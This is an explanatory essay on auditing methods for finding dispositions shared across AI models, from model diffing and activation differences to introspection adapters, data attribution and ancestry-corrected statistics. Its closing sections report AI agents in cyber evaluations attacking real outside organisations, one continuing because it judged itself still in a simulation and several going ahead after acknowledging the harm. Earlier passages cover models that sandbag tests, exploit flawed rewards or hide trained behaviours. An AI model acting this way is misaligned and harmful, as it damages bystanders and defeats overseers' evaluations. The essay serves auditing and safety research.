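Companies rarely let outsiders see the internal activity of their commercial models, so some methods of model diffing use only what the models write. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these methods. Both started with 1,000 prompts from real conversations and one answer to each prompt from each of two models.

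In the simpler method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. An algorithm grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". In the other method, a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the answers, and a sparse autoencoder recorded which features became active inside Llama, rather than inside the models being compared. The features that were active much more often for one model's answers became the hypotheses.

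An AI judge then checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and accuracy is the share of those on which the right model showed it more strongly. Earlier work had combined the two into one score:

score = frequency · (2 · accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The first is far more useful to someone looking for a rare disposition, so Kempf and colleagues reported frequency and accuracy separately. Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

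The researchers tried the methods on three pairs of models:

- An ordinary Qwen model and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods discovered that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. Only the simpler method noticed that its answers were much shorter, at 68 tokens on average instead of 496.
- An ordinary Gemma model and a version trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered the assumption.
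- Two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found undocumented changes in style. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall. Their hypotheses averaged above 87% accuracy for the first two pairs. For the Gemini releases, average accuracy was 63% for the simpler method and 72% for the autoencoder method. The simpler method described behaviour more abstractly, with average abstraction ratings of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder method. For example, where the simpler method reported that the new Gemini release used more tables, the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

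This result is useful to testers without internal access, but it does not show that looking inside models is unnecessary. Both methods relied on text that the compared models wrote, and the autoencoder was only another way to read that text. The measures also leave out any differences that a method missed.

Behavioural testing missed the fine-tuned Gemma model's habit of assuming that the user is female. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it. Even on those, the model did not assume a female user significantly more often than the ordinary model did. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have revealed the habit, but they did not test this.

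### Mapping models by how training changed them

Finding a cluster requires comparing many models at once. One way is to represent each fine-tuned model by the change that fine-tuning made to its internal activity. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, calculate

v = (1/N) Σ [h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)]

where h is the activity in the last layer at the end of a prompt x, and N is the number of prompts. They used only five prompts, all of which asked for a response without setting a real task. Fine-tuned models sometimes reveal their speciality even then. A model that had learned programming replied to one such prompt with code for testing prime numbers.

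The researchers fine-tuned 15 versions of each of three base models, three for each of five subjects: law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and programming. They measured how well the models separated by subject with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each model, a is the average distance to the others in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 1 and b is 3, the score s is 0.67. A score near 0 means the groups overlap. The table compares four ways of representing the same models.

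| What represents each model | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes to the weights | −0.035 | −0.060 | −0.034 | −0.043 |
| Positions of the largest weight changes | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| Answers to the five prompts | 0.221 | −0.053 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Change in activity on the five prompts | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.653 | 0.614 |

Activity therefore separated the groups far better than answers to the same prompts did, which is direct evidence that it can show a grouping the answers barely reveal. But the prompts contained no task, which put the answers at a disadvantage, and a tester would normally ask real questions. The score also measures separation between groups that were already known, so nobody had to discover them. And the groups differ in subject matter, which is closer to a capability than a disposition. A further experiment came closer to dispositions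 by using models trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers, including a collection meant to make replies more human. These models separated by dataset with a score of 0.93.

A habit that a model picks up alongside other training would be harder to see. Xu and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned a model on two subjects at once, the change in its activity was roughly the sum of the changes from each subject. Suppose that an odd habit contributes a change of length 1, and the rest of a model's fine-tuning contributes a change of length 10 in an unrelated direction. For two models that share only the habit, the cosine similarity of their total changes is

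1² / (1² + 10²) ≈ 0.01

Two models without the habit would score about 0, so the cluster would be very hard to see. The largest differences between models hide the smaller ones, as they do in maps of behaviour.

#### Models without a common base

Subtracting the base model's activity works only if the same position in the list means the same thing in every model. Separately trained models arrange their activity differently, and their lists may differ in length. Other comparisons of models' insides have similar limits. For example, measuring loss barriers, as Juneja and colleagues did, requires two sets of weights that a tester can blend.

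Xu and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. They first subtracted each model's own base and pooled the results for versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. All five subjects still formed groups, with a silhouette score of 0.39. The second test combined two sizes of Llama, whose lists have different lengths, so they replaced activity with a measure of the probability each model assigned to a set of sample continuations. Four of the five subjects formed groups, with a score of 0.32.

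Each test used only ten models, all from the Llama family. The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the method would work for models from different companies. The second test also lost most of the advantage of looking inside models, because it compared their predictions instead of their internal representations.

### Traces that may be too easy to read

Researchers can sometimes tell what a model learned from changes in its internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or quirk. They gave each organism and its original model the first few words of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activity between the two. They then turned this average into a list of related words and also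 used it to steer the organism's output.

One organism was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. Its word list included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee, even though the prompt didn't mention animals.

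The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send the models up to five prompts. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no internal evidence. The first agent identified specific details of the fine-tuning for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The advantage is large, but it may be smaller in models other than these organisms. When every training example concerns one topic, a model can reduce its error by representing that topic all the time, even while it reads unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found that the traces faded when they mixed other material into the training data. When half the data was other material, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. A habit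 like the fondness for goblins, which came from one reward among many, might also leave no detectable trace.

Model organisms have another weakness as a test of internal methods. Researchers must confirm that an organism has its flaw, so they choose flaws that they can bring out in its behaviour. An internal method can then succeed by recognising bad behaviour as the model produces it, which anyone reading the answers could also do. This success would not carry over to a model whose answers look harmless. A fairer test would apply the method only where the organism behaves normally. Minder and colleagues come close to this by using unrelated web text, but their organisms are still unusually easy to interpret, for the reason given earlier.

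### Training models to report their own habits

Another approach is to ask models what is unusual about them. Their unaided answers are unreliable, as Weckauff and colleagues found when similarly harmful models described themselves in opposite ways. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a small add-on that improves these reports:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, M, so that each acquires a known behaviour. Call the changes to copy i Δᵢ.
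2. Attach the same add-on, A, to every copy, and ask a general question, x, such as whether the model does anything unusual with certain prompts.
3. Adjust only A, so as to raise log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A), the log probability of a correct description, y.
4. Let the add-on describe copies that it has not seen, have a judge score the descriptions, and train it to prefer accurate ones to inaccurate ones.

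The researchers made 682 copies, mostly of Llama 3.3 70B, in eight categories. For example, one copy mentioned tidal pools regardless of context, and another played down fire risks. The finished adapter can be added to any other model fine-tuned from the same base.

Its main test was AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, whose makers had also trained them not to confess. An AI agent with the adapter made ten guesses at the behaviour, and at least one was right 59% of the time. That was only 6 percentage points above the next-best tool, which reached 53% without internal access. The best earlier tool with internal access reached 44%.

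Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had made two models that deliberately do badly on tests, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, these models reported such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not have it. Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit a flawed reward. It reported 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim that connected them.

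False reports are the main weakness, especially in a search for clusters. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter often makes models claim behaviours from the adapter's own training examples. If 100 ordinary models each answered one question, and 15.8% of answers contained the same false claim, about 16 models would appear to form a cluster. If each model gave 100 answers, an ordinary model would rarely make the claim in more than about 23% of them by chance, so a model that made it in 33% would stand out. But this assumes that ordinary models all make the false claim equally often, which they may not.

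The adapter also needs the models to share a common base, so it suits a search among the descendants of one model better than a search across companies. Even among those descendants, it is worse at getting models to report a habit that the whole family inherited. When the researchers added a hidden behaviour after training the adapter, models reported it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the behaviour was already in the model used to train the adapter, the rate was only 8% to 10%. Without the adapter, models never reported either behaviour.

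### From a behaviour to the training examples behind it

Once a tester has found a shared behaviour, the next step is to find its source. OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin", but many habits have no single word to search for. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) developed a method for such habits and used it on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They studied one stage of its post-training, which used 378,341 pairs of answers. Each pair had an accepted answer, which the training made more likely, and a rejected one.

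Suppose that the model gave answer r₀ to a prompt p before this training and r₁ afterwards. The method has the earlier model read both answers, and subtracts its average activity on one from its average activity on the other:

v_behaviour = h(p, r₁) − h(p, r₀)

It does the same for the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair. If the cosine similarity between the two differences is high, the training pair pushed the model in the direction its behaviour changed.

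The researchers calculated these similarities for a sample of real prompts and training pairs, then grouped the rows and columns of the resulting table without specifying a behaviour in advance. In one group of prompts, the later model had started putting headings in bold, and in another it gave longer replies to greetings. A third group contained harmful requests that the earlier model had refused and the later one sometimes fulfilled. In further tests, adding a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, could trigger this compliance. The later model complied 7.6% of the time on 120 harmful requests with such an instruction, but rarely without one.

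To check that they had found the cause, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the training. They compared this with removing the pairs an AI judge ranked most toxic, and with removing pairs at random. The table shows how often the retrained models complied.

| Pairs removed | Ranked by internal activity | Ranked by an AI judge | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
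| 12,000 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |

This is much stronger evidence of a cause than OpenAI published about its goblins. But it is not strong evidence that internal activity locates the cause better than reading the data does, because the judge did better with 3,000 pairs and the later differences are smaller than the variation among the random removals. Ranking the whole dataset did cost only about $30 with the internal method, instead of $500.

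The harmful pairs also came disproportionately from a few of the 20 models that had supplied the answers. Removing every pair whose accepted answer came from the four most overrepresented models cut compliance to 2.3%. Developers who collect answers from the same source models could therefore give their own models the same weakness. To check a suspected cluster, a tester could run the analysis on each member and compare the sources. But this requires the training data and an earlier version of each member, which few developers publish.

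### A discovery that starts inside the models

The strongest evidence for internal methods would be a case where they revealed a disposition in several models before any answer showed it, and where nobody had built the models for the test. The OLMo 2 result comes close, because the weakness arose by accident in an ordinary model and standard safety tests could easily miss it. However, Xiao and Aranguri started from prompts where the model's answers had already changed, and used internal activity to sort those changes and trace their source.

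The case would be clearer if the internal evidence came before the behavioural evidence. Suppose that three of 100 released models show a similar internal change, although all three have passed the usual behavioural tests. A tester could steer an ordinary model with that change to learn what it does, record a prediction, and only then write questions to bring out the behaviour in the three. If the three behaved as predicted and the other 97 did not, the tester would have found a cluster that the usual tests missed. If the three did not behave as predicted, the tester could not easily tell whether the change had no effect on their behaviour or the questions had failed to trigger it.

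## When shared behaviour is evidence of a real cluster

A search of models' answers or internal activity may find three models that all do the same odd thing. They may belong to a cluster, but the same result could also come from coincidence in a large enough search, from three copies of one ancestor, or from a faulty test of three ordinary models.

### How many models, and how many answers

In the threshold model of training accidents, the cluster held 3.3% of models. The chance that n independent models include at least one member is 1 − 0.967ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 90 models. Because one member is only an outlier, the tester needs more models to detect a cluster, about 190 for a 95% chance of including at least three members.

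Few studies come near that. Zhang and colleagues' study of specifications used twelve models. Even if all twelve were independent, the sample would have a 33% chance of including one member of such a cluster and less than a 1% chance of including three.

The cluster's members also have to show the behaviour during testing. If each shows it in 5% of its answers to a suitable question, each needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of showing it at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a 95% chance that all three members show it, each needs 80. Collecting 80 answers from each of 190 models requires 15,200 answers for one question and 152 million for 10,000 questions. A tester would have to start with a few answers to each question and collect more only where something looks odd.

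### False alarms

Asking many questions creates a different problem, because some will show an unusual group by chance. Suppose a tester checks each of 10,000 questions for such a group and flags a question when chance would produce the result less than once in 1,000 times. The tester will flag about ten questions even if there are no clusters.

The usual correction is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of questions. For a 5% risk of even one false alarm, the level for each question becomes 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.000005. A level this strict will miss weak habits. Asking the same models the ten flagged questions again is often better. If both rounds use the 0.001 level, the expected number of false alarms that survive both is 0.01. However, repetition only rules out luck, because a filter or a shared ancestor will produce the same result both times.

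Choosing the models after seeing the answers also produces false alarms. Suppose 100 independent models answer 10,000 questions, and each has a 1% chance of giving a strange answer to any question. Three or more models will give strange answers to about 800 of the questions. There are 161,700 ways to choose three models from 100, so the same three should give strange answers to the same two questions about eight times by chance. For three questions, the expected number of such coincidences is only about 0.03, so even one would be surprising.

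### Why relatives count for less

These figures assume that the models are independent, but most models are related to others. If ten models are derived from one parent and all share its habit, the tester has only one independent observation.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective number, the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. For n models in families of m,

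n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between members of a family. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With 100 models in ten families of ten and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 12. The formula is exact only for averages, so it is a rough guide to the chance of catching a rare trait. But the drop is so large that a tester who thinks 100 models are enough to find a 3.3% cluster may really have about a one-in-three chance.

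Adding more models from the same families provides little extra evidence. With this correlation of 0.8, ten families count as at most 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 independent models, however many members each has, while one model from each of 100 unrelated families would count as 100.

The right value of ρ depends on the behaviour. In Yang and Park's larger experiment, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variation between fine-tuned models, so ρ was 0.74 for models with the same parent. Their 430 models were therefore equivalent to about 56 independent models. McCoy's BERT models also shared a parent but differed greatly on some questions.

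### Inferring who is related to whom

Correcting for ancestry requires a family tree of the models, and developers often don't publish one. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted methods from population genetics to infer a tree from models' outputs. They calculated a distance between each pair of 111 open and 45 closed models, and the resulting tree matched the known relationships fairly well.

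A standard distance from genetics, named after the biologist Masatoshi Nei, shows how this kind of comparison can work. Geneticists use it to compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. For models, a prompt can play the part of the gene and the possible next words the part of its variants:

D = −ln [ Σ pₐqₐ / √(Σ pₐ² · Σ qₐ²) ]

Here pₐ and qₐ are how often the two models continue with word a. Suppose a prompt has two likely continuations, and model A picks the first 80% of the time, B 60% and C 10%. The distance is 0.06 between A and B, 0.44 between B and C, and 1.06 between A and C. A tree-building algorithm would join A and B first, then attach C further back. Real comparisons sum over many prompts.

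Family trees built from models' outputs can mislead, because models can be alike without being related. Yax and colleagues found that their distances between models also predicted benchmark scores, so the distances reflect ability as well as descent. Two unrelated models with the same odd habit might look related, and a tester who then corrected for their supposed shared ancestry would erase the evidence of a real cluster. It is safer to build the tree from prompts that have nothing to do with the habit.

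Later methods test only whether model g derives from model f. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derived model should still give many of the same outputs as its parent. The size of the change varies, so no fixed rate of agreement proves descent. The method therefore also compares g with unrelated control models, and counts g as derived from f only if g agrees with f significantly more than with every control. If g matched f on 30% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 22%, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the result depends on the choice of controls. If f and g both derived from a third model that the tester had left out, they could pass the test even though neither derived from the other.

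*Stemma* (2026) addresses commercial services, where a tester sees only the text a model returns and the provider may have added its own settings. The tester still needs the suspected parent's next-token probabilities, so outsiders could not use the method to compare two closed models. The method also assumes that the provider is not trying to evade the test.

### How biologists handle shared ancestry

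Suppose ten models in one family had a long stage of reinforcement learning and hide 8% of their mistakes, while ten in another family had a short stage and hide 3%. The difference may have arisen only once, when the two families split, so the twenty models may not be twenty independent pieces of evidence that long training is linked to hiding mistakes. Anything else that separates the families would explain the difference equally well. Biologists face the same problem when they compare species.

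Joseph Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts, from 1985, deals with this by comparing branches instead of species. At each fork in the tree, the biologist calculates

c = (x₁ − x₂) / √(t₁ + t₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the values of the trait on the two branches and t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of those branches. The division is there because lines that separated long ago have had more time to drift apart. Twenty species give 19 contrasts. In the example, 18 of them compare models that had the same length of training, and only one compares long training with short. The apparent sample of twenty has become a sample of one.

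Biologists estimate how many times a trait arose, and the same approach can be applied to a habit that a model either has or lacks. Of the 146 models derived from IBM's granite base model, 128 descend from two models. If all 128 had the same habit, it might still have arisen only once or twice. Three unrelated models with the habit would be better evidence that something causes it repeatedly, as the convergence view predicts.

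Models don't descend from one another exactly as species do. A merged model has several parents, and a distilled model may inherit its weights from one model and its behaviour from another, so a tree that gives each model only one parent will misplace some models.

### Shuffling the answers

To find out how strong a grouping would look by chance, a tester can use a permutation test, which shuffles answers among the models to break up any real grouping. Suppose three of 20 models give an odd answer to one question, and the same three give an odd answer to a second. If the tester shuffles the second set of answers, the odd ones are equally likely to land on any of 1,140 sets of three models. Only one of those sets matches the first, so the chance of a match is 1 in 1,140.

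*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) applied the idea to a much larger table, which recorded whether each of 18 models passed or failed tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and an algorithm sorted the tasks, not the models, into 25 clusters, mainly by which models failed them. The silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate, was only 0.119, and Saban wanted to know whether a score that low could have arisen by chance.

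The test went as follows:

1. Run the clustering and record the silhouette score. On this repeat run it was 0.140, with 23 clusters.
2. Take one model's results and shuffle them among the tasks. Do the same separately for every other model. Each model keeps its overall pass rate, but the models no longer tend to fail the same tasks.
3. Calculate the score again, leaving every task in its original cluster.
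4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The shuffled tables averaged −0.085, and none of them reached 0.140. If b of B shuffles do at least as well as the real data, the usual estimate of the probability is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

which here is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

This test was too easy to pass. A clustering algorithm finds groups even in noise, and those groups fit that noise better than they fit a shuffled version of it. A stricter test would cluster each shuffled table again and compare the best groupings, but Saban considered this impractical to do 1,000 times. Missing data made the test even easier. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the benchmarks, so Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. Half of the 1,253 tasks come from those benchmarks, so they all had the same twelve filled-in numbers, which made them look alike. Shuffling scattered those numbers and so reduced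 the artificial similarity. The result is therefore good evidence that the table is not random, but weak evidence that it contains 23 or 25 real groups.

#### The same test for models

To test whether a cluster of models is real, the tester can shuffle the answers to each question among the models. This preserves how common each odd answer is but breaks any tendency for the same models to give several of them. The tester should then repeat the whole search on every shuffled dataset, including the choice of which models to call a cluster. Testing 10,000 separate questions requires a significance level of 0.000005, which takes about 200,000 shuffles to reach.

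Shuffling answers freely among all the models also ignores which ones belong to the same family, so a significant result may show only that some of the models are related. Shuffling answers only within each family avoids this problem. Suppose the three odd models among the 20 all belong to a family of four. There are then only four ways to place the three odd answers, so the chance that the same three models give the odd answers to the second question rises from 1 in 1,140 to 1 in 4. If the three came from three different families of four, the chance would be 1 in 64, and a few more questions with the same result would be strong evidence of a real cluster.

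Shuffling only within families hides any habit that a whole family shares, as subtracting the family's average answers does, so the tester also needs to shuffle freely across families. A group that appears only under free shuffling probably reflects shared ancestry.

### When the test is at fault

Shuffling cannot correct a faulty test. In a second set of tasks, Saban found 21 conversations that GPT-5.4 failed 99% of the time and four other models never failed. The most likely cause is an error in how the test ran GPT-5.4. In a third set, an AI judge reported that three models had carried out a harmful instruction in 73% to 100% of runs, but the sandbox's records showed that they never had.

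The break-ins of 2026 raise the same problem with more at stake. During tests of their ability to attack computer systems, models from several companies entered real systems unrelated to the tests. A natural inference is that these models share a disposition to pursue a task without regard for outsiders.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six such runs among 141,006, involving three Claude models and three outside organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a seventh run, by an early version of another Claude model, and found nothing else as severe in a search of about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed cases too. But one company, Irregular, had built or run the tests for all four developers, and the models had internet access by mistake. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks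 another company during testing*, Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes a similar statement about Google's case.

Shared behaviour is stronger evidence of a cluster when ordinary models would rarely behave that way in the same test. Suppose cluster members would break into a real system 90% of the time. If ordinary models would do so 80% of the time, one break-in from each of four developers' models is only (0.9/0.8)⁴, or 1.6, times as likely from cluster members as from ordinary models. If ordinary models would do so 10% of the time, it is 6,561 times as likely. News reports can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because they cover the models that broke in but not those that reached the internet and did nothing.

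The figure of six in 141,006 doesn't provide the missing rate either. The relevant rate is the one among runs where a model could have mistaken a real system for its target, and most of the runs Anthropic reviewed may never have created that situation. The 141,006 were the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and its search missed some others that did have access, including the seventh run.

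One OpenAI incident did not depend on Irregular's mistake. OpenAI's models had earlier left an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) distinguishes this incident from OpenAI's Irregular case. No separate incident of this kind supports the Meta and Google cases.

#### Different responses to the same mistake

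The common setup may explain how the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved differently once there were signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 also carried on, reasoning that it was still in a simulation. An internal Anthropic model stopped. Google's Gemini stopped in all three runs, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, and Google did not regard those runs as misalignment.

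These differences are better evidence about dispositions than the break-ins, but they come from very few runs. A model that stops half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping in all three of its runs. When Anthropic reran parts of its internal model's test, the model usually kept going, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

#### The UK's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in July 2026, including runs where nothing went wrong. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

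| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing 17 actions with 2 exaggerates the evidence. One run can contain several connected actions, so runs are a better unit. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models were equally prone to misbehaving, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs about 1.7% of the time by chance.

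But the runs were not independent. UK AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity, in which later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. If only three of Mythos 5's nine affected runs began independently, and the tester leaves out the other six, the comparison becomes 3 in 37 against 1 in 35. Chance would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about a third of the time. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe there was no legitimate way to finish the task. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

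Even so, Mythos 5 stood out in the institute's test, which Irregular had not built. In Anthropic's later simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The evidence that Mythos 5 has an unusual disposition is therefore fairly strong, but there is only a cluster if other models share that disposition.

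#### From one model to a group

UK AISI looked for others in a follow-up study. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the most serious incident. They stopped the task just before Mythos 5 acted, edited the summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that its target was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. In a separate conversation, they asked it whether continuing would do harm.

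With about four edits, Mythos 5 acknowledged the harm more often than not. With all 16 edits, it still went ahead with the attack in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

This comparison covered seven models, five from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Six often went ahead in circumstances where they had said that doing so would harm real people. This is much better evidence than the break-ins, because every model faced the same situation and no result depended on Irregular's mistake. Among these seven, Opus 5.5 is the unusual one. It never went ahead, possibly in part because it more often recognised that the researchers were testing its alignment. The other six are unusual only by an outside standard, such as a written rule against harming bystanders.

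Which models belonged to the group also depended on how a question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic. A tester who used only that wording might report that the disposition is specific to Anthropic's models, even though the other wording would lead them to report it in models from more than one company.

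Seven models from two companies are too few to decide between those reports. If models from the same company correlate at 0.8, the seven count as about two independent models, and even at 0.5 they count as fewer than three. A better comparison would run models from all four developers through simulated versions of both Irregular's test and the institute's, with each run isolated from the others. About 60 runs of each model would usually be enough to confirm a difference as large as 21% versus 3%. If the same models went ahead in both tests while others stopped, neither Irregular's mistake nor the institute's instructions could explain the group. If the group also included models from several developers, shared ancestry would be a less likely explanation.
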